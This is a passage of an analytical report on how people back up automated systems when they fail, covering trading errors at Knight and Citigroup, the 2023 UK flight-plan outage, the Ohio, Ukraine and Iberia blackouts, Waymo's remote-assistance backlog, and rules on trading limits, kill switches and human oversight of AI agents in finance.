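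People were most reliable at repairing the immediate fault, but worse at generalising from it. In October 2011, ten months before its disaster, Knight ran a weekend test of its backup arrangements, then accidentally used the test data to quote prices on Monday morning and lost nearly $7.5 million. It limited that system's hours, changed its controls and added an item to a checklist, but it did not ask whether its other systems could also send mistaken orders. The SEC criticised Knight for changes "designed to prevent the exact problem at hand from recurring". The later disaster was a different problem with the same underlying weakness, since the router involved had no check on its output.

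### What incident reports cannot tell

The Knight staff who received 97 emails about Power Peg did not know, as readers do now, that it would cost the firm $460 million. Whether they were careless depends partly on how many similar emails they got on mornings when nothing happened. Suppose a team receives 100 automatic error messages every morning, and they matter on one morning in a thousand. At 30 seconds a message, the team would spend more than 800 hours reading for each morning that mattered. Preventing a $460 million loss would justify that time, but the team would have to decide to spend it without knowing what was at stake. It would do better to have software pick out messages about code that nobody should be running.

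Investigators' claims about what would have prevented a failure also vary in strength. The FCA concluded that a hard limit on the whole basket would have prevented the 2022 incident, which is almost certainly right because a $4 billion limit blocks a $444 billion order. The claim that a second technician would have noticed the missed server is weaker because it depends on how carefully the technician would have looked. Reviewers tend to miss the same things as the person whose work they review.

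Regulators write enforcement notices to establish that a firm broke particular rules, so they concentrate on missing controls and have less reason to explore why a decision seemed sensible at the time. Both Citigroup and Knight settled. The two UK notices agree on almost everything, but they share many passages nearly word for word, so their agreement adds little confidence. Both describe the fall in European share prices as coinciding with Citigroup's sales, without attributing the whole fall to those sales.

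Investigators could reconstruct what the software did in all four failures because it followed fixed rules. These cases are weaker evidence about AI agents that choose their own steps. A supervisor could still watch an agent's total exposure and cancel everything, but might find it harder to work out afterwards what the agent was trying to do or whether it would act the same way again.

The biggest gap in the record is failures that never became incidents. The PRA is unusual in describing several small ones, though it selected them to show a pattern of weak controls. Readers cannot tell from either notice how often the warning box had worked. Traders may have used its "Cancel all" button many times to stop bad orders that nobody outside the desk heard about. The notices could read much as they do now whether the box had caught 999 out of 1,000 serious mistakes or none. To find out how often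 the box worked, a firm would have to record every order that traders withdrew after a warning, with the reason, and every warning they dismissed. Citigroup's auditors had complained in 2020 that nobody was monitoring the dismissals.

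## Failures in infrastructure: what manual operation could carry

Air traffic controllers can direct aircraft without a computer that reads flight plans, but they need to know which aircraft are coming and where each one is going. On 28 August 2023, a bank holiday Monday and one of the busiest days of the year for UK aviation, the software that supplies this information stopped working. Staff at NATS, the company that controls aircraft flying over the UK, entered flight plans by hand until automatic processing resumed six hours later. They could do less than a tenth of the software's work this way, whereas Knight's staff could not have done any of their router's work.

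The Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), which regulates NATS, appointed an independent panel to investigate. NATS's account and the CAA's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) agree on the sequence of events, but not on all the reasons the recovery was slow.

### One flight plan and two places called DVL

Airlines file a plan for each flight. Eurocontrol, a European agency, adds extra waypoints (named points along the route) and sends the plan to the countries the aircraft will cross. Software at NATS's centre in Swanwick, in southern England, then picks out the UK part of the route and converts it into a format the UK's older air traffic system can read.

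At 8:32 the software received a plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. It found where the aircraft would enter UK airspace and searched for where it would leave. Eurocontrol had added the exit point, so it did not appear in the airline's original plan, and the software tried the waypoints after it instead. One was Deauville in northern France, code DVL. The original plan contained a DVL, but it was Devil's Lake in North Dakota, about 4,000 nautical miles away, which the aircraft had already passed. The software now had a flight that left the UK before entering it, so it shut itself down to avoid sending controllers a false route.

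A backup computer took over, received the same plan, followed the same logic and shut down too. All this took less than 20 seconds.

The plan then stayed at the front of a queue in the message system that feeds the two computers. The message system removed a plan only after the flight-plan software confirmed receiving it, which the software could not do after shutting down. Each time engineers restored the connection, the plan arrived again and caused another shutdown. Staff had set up a separate holding queue for new messages and believed nothing was getting through, so they ruled out a single bad flight plan and looked for a more complicated fault.

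### Why an identical backup did not help

The backup had its own power supply and stood in a different room, so a failed component in one computer would not have affected the other. If each computer breaks down on one day in a thousand, independently of the other, both will break down on the same day only about once in a million days. But the backup gives no protection against a fault in their shared software. If such a fault appears on one day in a thousand, it stops both computers on those days.

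NATS could have bought different software for the backup, as it does for its most safety-critical systems, such as radar and radio. It told the panel that developing, connecting and checking a second program is expensive. Neither NATS nor the supplier, Frequentis Comsoft, knew of any air traffic service that used different backup software for flight plans.

A simpler remedy would have been to set the plan aside after it stopped the first computer, instead of giving it to the second. The supplier agreed, with hindsight, that the design should have ruled out the second attempt. NATS defended the shutdown but did not persuade the CAA panel. It argued that the software could not determine whether one plan or many were at fault, and that the error had prevented the software from completing the checks needed to pass the plan to a person.

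NATS's defence became weaker in June 2024, when one of its engineers tested the original 2018 version of the software on the same flight plan. That version flagged the route as invalid, sent it to staff for manual handling and carried on with the next plan. The check had disappeared in 2021, when the supplier rewrote part of the code. NATS had never known about the check, so it had no reason to look for it in the new version. NATS ran more than 400,000 flight plans through that version before accepting it, but none had the combination that caused the failure.

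Staff could easily have resolved the original error by entering one flight plan by hand. They normally use the manual terminals to correct the few plans that the software rejects. This manual fallback had far too little capacity for the shutdown that followed.

Switching to a backup works when the backup does not share the fault. On 30 July 2025, NATS resolved a radar failure "by quickly switching to the back-up system", according to a spokesperson quoted in Topham (2025), *Air traffic control failure an isolated incident, says UK minister after meeting*. The failure lasted 20 minutes, though airlines still cancelled more than 150 flights, according to International Airport Review's *Second major air traffic control technical outage in two years*. NATS's use of different software for radar may have helped, but an identical backup would have worked just as well if the cause was a broken component.

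### Sixty plans an hour

The software handles 700 to 800 flight plans an hour at busy times and about 900 at its peak, while staff could enter about 60 an hour manually. Swanwick had seven terminals for entering plans, but the incoming plans all came out of a single printer, in a different format that staff had to translate as they typed. NATS's other centre, at Prestwick in Scotland, had two more terminals, but its staff had been trained only to make small corrections. NATS thought using the Prestwick terminals would have made only a marginal difference, which seems plausible because the single printer was already slowing down the seven at Swanwick.

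The air traffic system always holds the plans for the next four hours, so NATS did not need 800 plans an hour straight away. But these plans go out of date as aircraft change their routes, speeds and departure times, so staff had to spend much of their limited typing capacity on corrections for aircraft already in the air. NATS says it would have to restrict traffic after about two hours however many plans it stored, because a larger store would mostly add outdated plans. On the day, some people at NATS wrongly thought that restrictions would come only towards the end of the four hours.

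NATS reduced the permitted traffic in steps:

| In force from | Flights allowed per hour | State of the stored plans |
|---|---|---|
| 11:00 | 360 | About an hour and a half left |
| 12:30 | 60 | Almost used up |
| 13:00 | 30 | Used up |

The first limit could be far above 60 because the store still covered most flights. Once the store was nearly empty, the limit fell to the rate at which staff could enter plans. It then fell further as neighbouring countries sent more and more messages about aircraft that would reach the UK within 30 to 40 minutes, and staff had to enter those first.

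NATS recorded no safety incidents that day. Controllers never had to handle more aircraft than they had information for, because Eurocontrol could hold flights on the ground at European airports. It could not hold flights from elsewhere or aircraft already over the Atlantic, so NATS had to limit traffic well before the stored plans ran out. It announced the first limit at 10:45. Staff also used their judgement to find individual flights that controllers could safely accept on top of the quota, and let 365 of them go.

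UK airspace handled 5,592 flights that day, about three quarters of the number forecast. That share includes the hours before the failure, so capacity fell further than this in the early afternoon. The panel estimated that the failure affected more than 700,000 people and cost £75 million to £100 million. NATS accepts that keeping the air safe moved some of the risk to the ground, for example to crowded airport terminals. Its manual fallback kept flying safe, which was all it was meant to do, but airlines and passengers had no fallback for the lost capacity.

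### Who isolated the faulty message

NATS has four levels of engineering support. First-level engineers are always on site and can each work on 50 to 60 systems. They restarted the software at 8:59, and it failed again. At 9:06 they phoned a second-level engineer, who knew this system better but was on call at home. After an hour of remote attempts, the engineer set off for Swanwick to restart the hardware, and arrived at 11:47. Restarting the hardware did not work either. NATS first contacted the third-level specialist at 11:53. The specialist found an unfamiliar message in the logs and called Frequentis Comsoft at 12:39.

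By 12:58 the supplier had told staff how to move the stuck messages into another queue, though it did not yet know why one of them stopped the software. In May 2021, Citigroup's staff had also acted before they knew the cause when, according to the PRA, they cancelled a client order that was flooding an exchange with repeated orders. After 12:58, restarting and testing the system took most of the remaining hour and a half, with some time lost because the first server to restart could not verify an engineer's password.

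NATS accepts that an earlier call to the supplier would probably have shortened the failure. It calculates that without the engineer's 95-minute journey the solution would have come at 11:23, too late to avoid the first restrictions. But saving those 95 minutes would also have let automatic processing resume at about 12:52 instead of 14:27, and NATS might not have needed the tightest limit. A call at 8:40 might have saved more time, though perhaps not the full four hours. The supplier told the panel that the engineers' failed attempts had helped it rule out several causes.

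The two reports differ on whether NATS had the right people available. NATS lists as a positive finding that staff were "appropriately trained, qualified and rostered", but its report also notes that engineers did not take part in the regular incident exercises that controllers and managers had. The engineers also had little experience of unusual events because the systems rarely failed, which is Bainbridge's problem of the reliable system applied to the people who repair it. NATS describes the third-level specialists as on call in one passage and not on call in another. The panel found that they were not normally on call, and that the second-level engineer's absence from the site was one reason for the slow recovery.

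The staff followed the roster, but NATS based it on planned engineering work. Engineers schedule little maintenance for a bank holiday, which was one of the busiest days for passengers.

### What more manual capacity would have cost

The panel asked NATS to price two ways of having more people ready. One was to keep second-level engineers on site at both centres around the clock, which would take 102 more staff and cost £11.5 million to £16.9 million a year. NATS doubted that these engineers could maintain their expertise, because existing engineers learn the systems by working on projects during office hours. The panel suggested providing the extra cover only in summer and at other busy times.

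NATS would need about 200 more people during the seven busiest months, at £10.75 million a year, to process 80 percent of the software's volume by hand. This would break even if such a failure happened every seven to nine years and the extra staff prevented the whole loss of £75 million to £100 million. The software had run for almost five years before it failed, so this is conceivable. But the staff would be a fallback for only one of NATS's roughly 270 systems, and NATS expected them to make more errors than the software, enough to be unsafe. The panel agreed that the expense was not justified and asked for more modest improvements. Restoring the lost software check would probably have been much cheaper than either option.

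In December 2025 the CAA's *Recommendations from the Independent Review of NERL's August 2023 Flight Planning System* (2025) still listed the recommendation on manual and other contingency arrangements as open, although NATS had created a traffic volume manager post. The CAA's *Addendum* (2026) closed the recommendation after NATS supplied more evidence, but gave no new figure for how many flight plans staff could enter per hour.

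### After the repair

The repaired software processed the next four hours of flight plans in about nine minutes. If those plans arrived at 750 an hour, staff would have needed 50 hours to type them in. Many passengers still waited for the rest of the week, because airlines had far less spare capacity to clear their backlog than the software did.

Some of the restored airspace went unused because airlines had already cancelled flights without knowing how long the restrictions would last. At 8:30 that evening, Gatwick expected four arrivals an hour instead of about 20. Airlines and airports told the panel that an earlier warning would have let them prepare. NATS worried that warnings about problems its engineers might fix within minutes could cause needless disruption. Both concerns are reasonable, and an early message could address them by giving the likelihood of a restriction and the time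 of the next update. The panel recommended earlier notification and frequent updates, ideally at times agreed in advance.

### Ohio in 2003: operators who did not know their alarms had failed

NATS's engineers knew at once that the software had stopped. Control-room staff at FirstEnergy, an electricity company in Ohio, had no such warning on 14 August 2003, the day of a blackout that cut off about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. Their alarm program stopped working at 2:14 p.m., but their screens stayed on, so the lack of alarms seemed to mean that nothing was wrong.

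The joint US-Canadian task force found that the server running the alarm program failed at 2:41. Its programs moved automatically to a backup server, but the alarm program was still stuck, and the backup failed 13 minutes later. FirstEnergy's computer staff restarted the main server, but they did not check with the operators that the alarms were working again.

Three high-voltage lines touched trees and switched off between 3:05 and 3:41. Neighbouring companies phoned to report signs of trouble, but FirstEnergy's operators gave these calls too little weight because their own system showed nothing wrong. Shortly before 4:06 another important line failed under the extra load, and the blackout spread across the region within minutes. The task force concluded that cutting about 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before that line failed could have prevented the blackout.

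The operators could have started cutting off customers by hand. They had almost two hours after the alarms failed and 25 minutes after the third line was lost, but they lacked a reason to act. The people who phoned them, much like the callers to the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, had information that did not depend on the broken alarm program, but the operators put more trust in the absence of alarms.

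Another computer could have sent the alarm program a test signal every minute and sounded a separate buzzer if it got no reply. This would have been simpler than training operators to cut off customers, which would not have solved the problem. Bainbridge had asked in 1983 who notices when an automatic alarm is not working. In Ohio, nobody noticed for more than an hour that the alarm program had failed.

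### Ukraine in 2015: switching the power back on by hand

On 23 December 2015, attackers took control of computers at three regional electricity companies in Ukraine and switched off the supply at dozens of substations, the local sites that pass electricity on to customers. About 225,000 customers lost power. The attackers also wiped computers and damaged the devices that carried commands to the substations, so control-room staff could not simply switch the power back on.

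Crews drove to the substations and switched the power back on by hand. Supply returned within about six hours, but the companies had to operate with less automation for some time afterwards.

People could restore nearly all of the output here, while NATS's staff managed less than a tenth. The main difference is how often the work recurs. Once someone closes a switch at a substation, electricity flows until someone opens it again. Ten crews could deal with 30 substations by visiting three each. At NATS another 800 plans arrived every hour, so finishing one batch did not reduce the work in the next.

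The crews also had advantages that another company might lack. Their substations still had switches that could be operated by hand on site, and enough people who knew how to use them lived nearby. The rest of the national grid was still running, so they were reconnecting customers to a live supply. An electricity company that had sold its vans, or installed switches that worked only by remote command, would have had to repair its computers before it could restore power. Manual operation also became more demanding after the first few hours, because someone had to watch or visit sites that a control room normally supervises from a distance.

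### Iberia in 2025: 24 seconds to fail, 16 hours to restore

On 28 April 2025, more than 50 million people in Spain and Portugal lost power, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. Two engineers from unaffected countries led the investigation by a panel of 49 experts from grid companies and regulators. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, found a combination of causes, mostly related to high voltage.

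Power stations disconnect themselves when the voltage gets too high. To keep it down, Spanish operators use *shunt reactors*, large coils that absorb *reactive power*. Reactive power flows back and forth in the grid without doing useful work, and a surplus raises the voltage. Generators can absorb it too, but many Spanish solar and wind plants did not adjust how much they absorbed when the voltage changed. The operators connected and disconnected the coils manually.

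In the 40 minutes before the blackout, power on the grid swung back and forth in three bursts of two to five minutes, according to an early analysis by EPRI (2025), a US research institute. Operators in Spain and France responded with an agreed procedure, which included switching a cable between the two countries to a fixed flow. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, calls this a highly effective way to calm such swings, and the expert panel agrees that it worked. But the measures also reduced the load on the lines, which raised the voltage. Staff had disconnected some of the coils during the swings, when the voltage was low, and now needed them again. By 12:32 coils with about 58 percent of the total capacity were connected, and staff had no time to connect the rest.

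The voltage was still within the permitted range, but near the top of that range operators had almost no margin before generators could disconnect. Spain allowed up to 435 kilovolts on its main lines, while some generators could disconnect at 435 or 440, according to Bayern Innovativ's *Entsoe presents final report for Iberia power outage*.

The failure then developed too quickly for anyone to intervene:

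| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | 355 megawatts of generation disconnect near Granada |
| 12:33:16 | Another 727 megawatts disconnect in Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | Another 928 megawatts disconnect across several provinces |
| 12:33:19 | The Iberian grid falls out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The ordinary power lines to France and Morocco disconnect |

Each plant that disconnected stopped absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose and more plants disconnected. An operator who understood the first event instantly would have had 19 seconds to act before the second.

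Automatic defences were fast enough, but they were built for a shortage of generation, which they relieve by cutting off customers. They did this on 28 April but could not stop a collapse caused by high voltage. Cutting off customers can make high voltage worse, because their equipment absorbs reactive power. The same action might have saved the grid in Ohio in 2003, but it did not help in Spain, and operators who had rehearsed only that action would have been unprepared for a high-voltage collapse.

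heise online's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula* reads the final report as naming a lack of automation among the causes. That is a fair reading of the part about the coils. Extra staff might have connected more of them in the preceding minutes, but nobody could have done so once the plants began to disconnect. The panel recommends better automatic voltage control by generators, and ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* describes the proposed solutions as technically available already. People would still decide, hours ahead, how much spare capacity to keep for absorbing reactive power. They are well suited to that decision because they have time to make it.

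People also had time to act after the collapse, when they directed the restoration. Portugal had its supply back after about 12 hours and Spain after almost 16. Operators cannot reconnect a whole country at once, because generation has to match demand at every step. They start a few power stations that can run without an outside supply, connect some customers, let the system settle and then add more. If they go too fast, the restored part can fail again. Red Eléctrica says the connection to France was crucial because it supplied electricity from a working grid.

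Restoring a grid after a complete blackout is demanding manual work, though operators used plenty of equipment to do it. They cannot learn it on the job, because Europe had not had such a severe blackout for more than 20 years and an operator could spend most of a career without doing a full restoration. The panel recommends more work on the ability to restart power stations without outside power, and on testing, communication and reconnection.

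### San Francisco in 2025: too many cars asking at once

A person can also be the fallback for a machine that still works but needs help with a decision. When a traffic light is dark, Waymo's driverless cars treat the junction as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car first sends a remote employee a request to confirm its choice. On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across a large part of San Francisco, and many cars sent these requests at about the same time.

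Waymo wrote afterwards that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dark traffic lights that day, but that a spike in requests from the cars had created a backlog. Some cars waited for an answer and added to the congestion. The company paused its service and instructed its cars to pull over and park.

Each request was easy for a person to answer. But there were only enough remote staff if cars needed help at different times, and during the power cut many needed it at once. Suppose the staff can answer 20 requests a minute and normally receive five, which leaves three quarters of their capacity spare. If a power cut raises the number to 40, the queue grows by 20 a minute. After 15 minutes, 300 cars are waiting, and the last one has to wait another 15 minutes for an answer.

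Stopping is usually safe for one uncertain car, but dozens of cars stopped in the street can block other drivers and emergency vehicles. Waymo said it would give its cars more information about power cuts so that they could proceed with fewer confirmations. If employees had confirmed nearly all of the cars' decisions, the requests took a lot of time and added little safety, so reducing them makes sense. If employees had often caught mistakes, Waymo would do better to take cars off the road early in a power cut, as NATS limited flights, so that employees can answer the remaining requests.

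### Which work could wait

| Case | Time people had | What they could do by hand | Could the process safely slow or stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK flight plans | About two hours before restrictions | About 60 of 800 plans an hour | Yes for aircraft on the ground, no for those in the air |
| Ohio | Almost two hours | Cut off enough customers to relieve the lines, if they had known | Only by cutting off some customers |
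| Ukraine | None before the power cut, hours after it | Restore almost all of the supply | It had already stopped, and customers could wait a few hours |
| Iberia | Minutes to manage the voltage, then seconds | Connect some of the coils, and later direct the restoration | Not during the collapse |
| Waymo | Seconds to minutes for each request | Answer requests at the normal rate | Yes for a few cars, less so for many |

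The share of work that people can do by hand is a poor guide to how much harm a failure will cause. NATS's staff could handle one of the smallest shares by hand, but they kept everyone safe because most of the flights could wait on the ground. FirstEnergy's operators could have done everything the situation required, but their failure to act contributed to a blackout for 50 million people. An organisation judging a fallback therefore has to consider what happens to the work left undone.

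If that work can wait, the organisation can run at reduced capacity, as long as someone limits the inflow before the queue becomes dangerous. NATS did this well. It based the limit on what people could handle, tightened it as conditions got worse and let staff make exceptions. It was less well prepared for a long failure. The checklist for traffic-flow staff listed an expected outage of up to an hour, but this one lasted six hours.

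Manual operation also required equipment and skill in the same place. Prestwick had terminals but nobody who could use them to enter a full plan. The Ukrainian companies had both switches and people who could operate them. Spain had coils and trained operators, but connecting the coils took too long for the failure that occurred. An inventory of fallback equipment would have looked reassuring in all three places, so an organisation learns more from an exercise in which staff have to use the equipment.

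Such an exercise should include the loss of the backup as well as the main system. When NATS tested its central monitoring system in 2018, it did not consider what would happen if both flight-plan computers shut down. When both did, the monitoring system could not control either of them. Engineers found another way to access the computers, so this caused no delay. After the failure, NATS began to plan exercises for its engineers as well as its controllers, and the UK aviation industry held its first joint exercise in February 2025. Investigators choose their recommendations with hindsight, so these exercises will be most useful if they also include failures that are very different from the last one.

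## Limits, stop controls and approval rules: what is required and what is practised

When NATS lost its flight-plan software, managers could see when the stored plans would run out, and they cut traffic before then. If a process does its damage within seconds, people have to set the limit in advance and let a machine apply it. They then affect the outcome mainly through the limit they set and what they do after the automatic stop.

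### How the automatic controls work

| Control | Who sets the threshold | How fast it acts | What stopping costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trade limit | The trading firm or its broker | Within milliseconds, before the order leaves the firm | A genuine order may miss its price |
| Cancelling all open orders | The firm | Seconds, once somebody decides to do it | The firm keeps everything it has already bought |
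| Market-wide halt | Exchanges and their regulators | Almost at once when an index crosses a set level | Nobody can sell, including people who need the cash |
| Protective relay | Engineers at the grid company or power station | About a tenth of a second | Customers lose power, or other lines take on the load |
| Planned slower mode | Whoever runs the service | Seconds to minutes | Delays and a backlog |

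A firm that uses a pre-trade limit checks each order against a fixed number before sending it. A price collar, for example, might reject any bid more than 5 percent above the last traded price. The check is simple enough to run on every order, and it can prevent even the first bad trade. But a limit on single orders does not control their total. A faulty program could send 1,000 orders of €9,000 each, all below a limit of €10,000, and spend €9 million. The firm therefore also needs a limit on the running total.

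Cancelling every open order can leave a firm with a trade half finished. Suppose it has bought €50 million of shares and is selling futures to protect itself against a fall in their price. If it cancels its orders when only half the futures are sold, €25 million of the shares are unprotected, and a 2 percent fall would cost €500,000. That loss is small compared with the damage from a fault like Knight's, but it is a lot to lose over a false alarm. A firm that works this out beforehand can tell its staff how sure they need to be of a fault before they cancel the orders.

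A protective relay measures the current and voltage on a power line and opens a switch when the readings look like a short circuit. If the setting is too sensitive, the relay can disconnect a healthy line when the grid most needs it. The Ohio line whose loss spread the 2003 blackout was overloaded, and its heavy current and low voltage resembled those of a short circuit. North American standards now generally require these relays to let a line carry 150 percent of its rated load without disconnecting. One stated purpose is to keep relays from interfering with operators' ability to take remedial action. Engineers who choose the setting decide which overloads to leave to operators, who may have several minutes to respond, and which to leave to the relay.

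Slowing an automated system instead of stopping it keeps some of the work going. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, treats this as a kind of kill switch. The June draft of its *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes a range from complete shutdown to "graduated degradation", in which a system passes from autonomous to human operation. Slowing a system only helps if the work can't move to another one. During the 2010 flash crash, the New York Stock Exchange slowed electronic trading in shares whose prices were moving fast, so that people on its floor could find buyers, but other exchanges kept trading the same shares at full speed.

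### Whether trading halts calm markets

A halt gives buyers time to find out what has happened. The prospect of one can also make people sell sooner, because they fear trading will stop before they can. Economists call this the *magnet effect*, since the limit seems to pull the price towards it.

The best-known example is from China in January 2016. A new rule halted trading for 15 minutes when the main share index fell 5 percent and closed the market for the day at 7 percent. Prices reached both levels on the rule's first day and again three days later, when the market closed within half an hour of opening. The regulator then suspended the rule. Anyone who still wanted to sell after the first halt had to do so before the index fell another two percentage points. US exchanges leave sellers much more room, pausing for 15 minutes at falls of 7 and 13 percent and closing for the day at 20 percent.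 The Chinese episode fits the magnet effect, but shares were also falling for other reasons, including worries about the currency.

Chen, Petukhov and colleagues show in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024) how the effect can arise even when investors behave sensibly. In their model, the prospect of a halt lowers prices and makes them more volatile, which raises the chance of reaching the threshold. Evidence from real markets is mixed. Cho, Russell and colleagues (2003) studied the Taiwan Stock Exchange, which limited how far each share's price could move in a day. They found that prices accelerated towards the upper limit, but found only weak evidence of acceleration towards the lower limit, which suggests that panic selling alone does not explain the effect.

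*How Effective Are Trading Pauses?* (Hautsch and Horvath, 2019) examined the pauses in individual US shares that regulators introduced after the flash crash. Traders changed their behaviour when they expected a pause. The pauses tended to break price trends and helped the market find a new price, but volatility and trading costs were higher afterwards. This suggests that pauses are more useful for giving traders time to work out what a share is worth than for calming them.

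US market-wide trading halts took effect four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. An industry working group concluded that the halts seemed to have calmed the market without doing harm. Its members came from exchanges and trading firms, so they were partly judging their own arrangements. They also had no similar market without a halt for comparison. March 2020 may have gone better than January 2016 because the US thresholds are widely spaced, but two episodes are too few to be sure.

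### What trading firms have to install

The SEC's 2010 Market Access Rule (Rule 15c3-5) applies to brokers that trade directly on an exchange or give customers access to one. Their controls must be reasonably designed to reject orders that would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, have the wrong size or price, or look like duplicates. The broker generally has to keep these controls under its direct and exclusive control, so customers cannot switch them off. Its chief executive certifies every year that the controls comply.

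The rule does not require a person to approve orders or to be able to route them by hand. People choose the limits, review how well they work, and receive reports of completed trades. Because the firm sets its own limits, it can formally comply with a limit so high that it would rarely stop an order. An inspector would learn more by comparing each limit with the largest genuine order of the past year than by checking that a limit exists.

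The European Union's rules for algorithmic trading, in force since 2018, are more detailed. A firm must be able to cancel all its unexecuted orders, and it must have price collars, maximum order sizes, and limits on how many messages it sends to an exchange. It also needs a *throttle*, which automatically disables a trading system after a set number of repeated executions until a designated member of staff switches it back on. This reverses the usual arrangement, in which a person has to stop the system. The throttle is aimed at the kind of fault that Knight's router had.

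Real-time alerts have to appear within five seconds of the event. At the rate of Knight's router, a program could make about 7,500 trades before anyone saw a warning, and another 90,000 if the person took a minute to react. Alerts therefore cannot replace automatic limits. They are most useful for problems the limits don't catch, such as a program that trades within every limit but keeps losing money.

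Firms must also stress-test their systems at twice the highest number of messages and twice the highest trading volume of the previous six months. The rules do not set a similar volume for a person who would have to take over some of this work.

### Credit decisions and critical infrastructure

The EU's AI Act imposes its main oversight requirements on systems it classes as high-risk. These include AI that evaluates individuals' creditworthiness, except when used to detect fraud, and safety components in road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. The credit category does not cover loans to companies, and the high-risk list does not include trading algorithms.

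The infrastructure category is narrower than it sounds. The Act's explanatory recitals describe safety components as systems that protect infrastructure or people but are not necessary for the infrastructure to function. One example is a system that monitors water pressure. On that reading, a program that sets the output of hundreds of power stations could fall outside the category because the grid needs it to function.

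Article 14 requires a high-risk system to be designed so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, recognise automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe state. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The organisation must also monitor the system and suspend it if it presents a serious enough risk.

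EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone these requirements for credit and infrastructure from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The delay gives organisations time to test whether their overseers can do what the Act depends on them to do. Green wanted evidence of this before any agency relied on human oversight. The Act requires competent overseers but does not specify how many errors they should catch, or how many files a loan clerk should decide unaided to stay in practice.

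For borrowers, other EU rules may do more to preserve manual capacity. Data-protection law already gives people a right to human intervention when a computer alone makes a decision that significantly affects them. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in December 2023 that a credit score can itself count as such a decision if the lender relies heavily on it. A newer consumer-credit directive, due to apply from 20 November 2026, lets applicants ask for an explanation and a human review whenever automated processing was part of the assessment.

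A bank needs capable staff to honour this right. If it refuses 1,000 applications a day, 5 percent of those applicants ask for a review and each review takes half an hour, the reviews take 25 hours of clerks' time a day. That keeps three or four people in regular practice, but they could not take over the whole task. They also see only refused applicants who asked for a review, so they get little practice at spotting a loan that the software should have refused.

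Operators of industrial equipment have guidance instead of binding rules. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies in six other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* in December 2025. Operational technology means the computers that control physical equipment, such as pumps and switches. The guidance warns that staff who rely on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. It recommends keeping people responsible for decisions and building in safe fallbacks, and it advises against using large language models to make safety decisions. This last recommendation is the easiest to check, because an auditor can see whether a language model is connected to a safety control.

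### How much practice the rules require

Nuclear power has one of the clearest minimums for time on the job. To keep a US reactor operator's licence active, an operator must work at least seven eight-hour shifts or five twelve-hour shifts in the role every quarter. Anyone who falls short must spend at least 40 hours on shift under another operator's direction before working alone again. But most shifts are uneventful, so 56 hours in the control room may include very little practice at handling faults. The annual operating test, usually held in a simulator, has to cover that skill.

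US airline pilots must meet a similar activity count of three take-offs and landings in 90 days. Since March 2019, airlines have also had to train pilots in a simulator to fly by hand in specific difficult situations, including slow flight and the loss of reliable speed readings. This training is closer than a routine landing to what pilots would need when automation fails.

These minimums exist where regulators license individuals. A bank clerk has no licence, so the bank decides how much practice is enough. The bank pays for that practice, while borrowers bear part of the cost of mistakes. Gan and Gan's model predicts that an organisation in this position will maintain too little skill.

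### Financial regulators reconsider the human in the loop

In finance, AI agents have made it harder to defend the older assumption that a person can approve each decision. Alexander (2026) reported in May, in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, that executives from the Bank of England and the FSB thought it more important for somebody to remain accountable overall than to approve every decision. On 30 June, Sarah Breeden, who is responsible for financial stability at the Bank of England, gave a speech to a central bankers' conference, *Agents of change* (2026). She said that relying on a human in the loop for all agent actions was "unlikely to be realistic" and that existing rules were not written with autonomous agents in mind.

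Breeden is also concerned that many firms' agents could respond to the same event in the same way and together cause a crash, even if each stays within its own limits. Suppose 50 firms each have a limit of €200 million, and each sells €100 million of the same shares within a minute. No firm would exceed its limit, but the market would have to absorb €5 billion in sales. Breeden raised the possibility of market-wide guardrails, such as circuit breakers or kill switches, that would limit or stop trading if faulty AI models caused a meltdown.

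Exchanges already have halts triggered by price falls, whether or not AI caused the fall. A switch that stopped only AI trading would require a way to identify that trading, and it would also stop any AI programs that were buying. Breeden did not propose a design. The Bank is working with the Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements on simulations to find which features make agents move as a herd, which seems a sensible step before anyone decides what such a switch should do. Breeden noted that trading firms so far mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research.

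The FSB published its draft on 10 June. It warned that agents could depart from a firm's intentions without staff noticing or being able to intervene quickly, according to The Star's *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026). The draft kept human approval of every decision as an option for cases where accuracy matters more than speed, such as a health insurance claim. It also described "AI-in-the-loop", in which software monitors for problems and people respond to its alerts, and "human-in-command", in which people decide an agent's autonomy and limits.

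The FSB wrote that some monitoring might have to be continuous or "performed by AI", with people still accountable for the results. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* treated this as the draft's main direction. It also reported that JPMorgan planned to deploy agents in 2026 that could run for hours, although the bank's chief analytics officer said that longer-running agents were not yet ready for corporate use because of security concerns.

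That headline gives AI monitoring more weight than it had in the draft, which listed many human controls beside it. A person would approve payments above a certain value, or two people would have to authorise them. Firms could deny agents direct access to payment systems. They would also look for reviewers who approved everything, or who overrode the agent so often that the agent was probably doing the wrong job. The results of this last check are hard to interpret unless errors are planted among the requests, because a reviewer who approves 99 percent of them may be seeing almost nothing but good ones.

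### How industry replied and what changed

The FSB's *Summary of document history* (2026) lists replies from banking associations in the United States, Germany and Spain, and from insurers, consultancies and individuals. The Global Financial Markets Association (GFMA), a trade body for large banks, broadly agreed with the draft's account of the risks and welcomed its recognition that avoiding AI can be risky (GFMA, 2026). It asked the FSB to keep its approach based on principles and proportionate to the risk, and did not want the practices or case studies turned into prescriptive rules.

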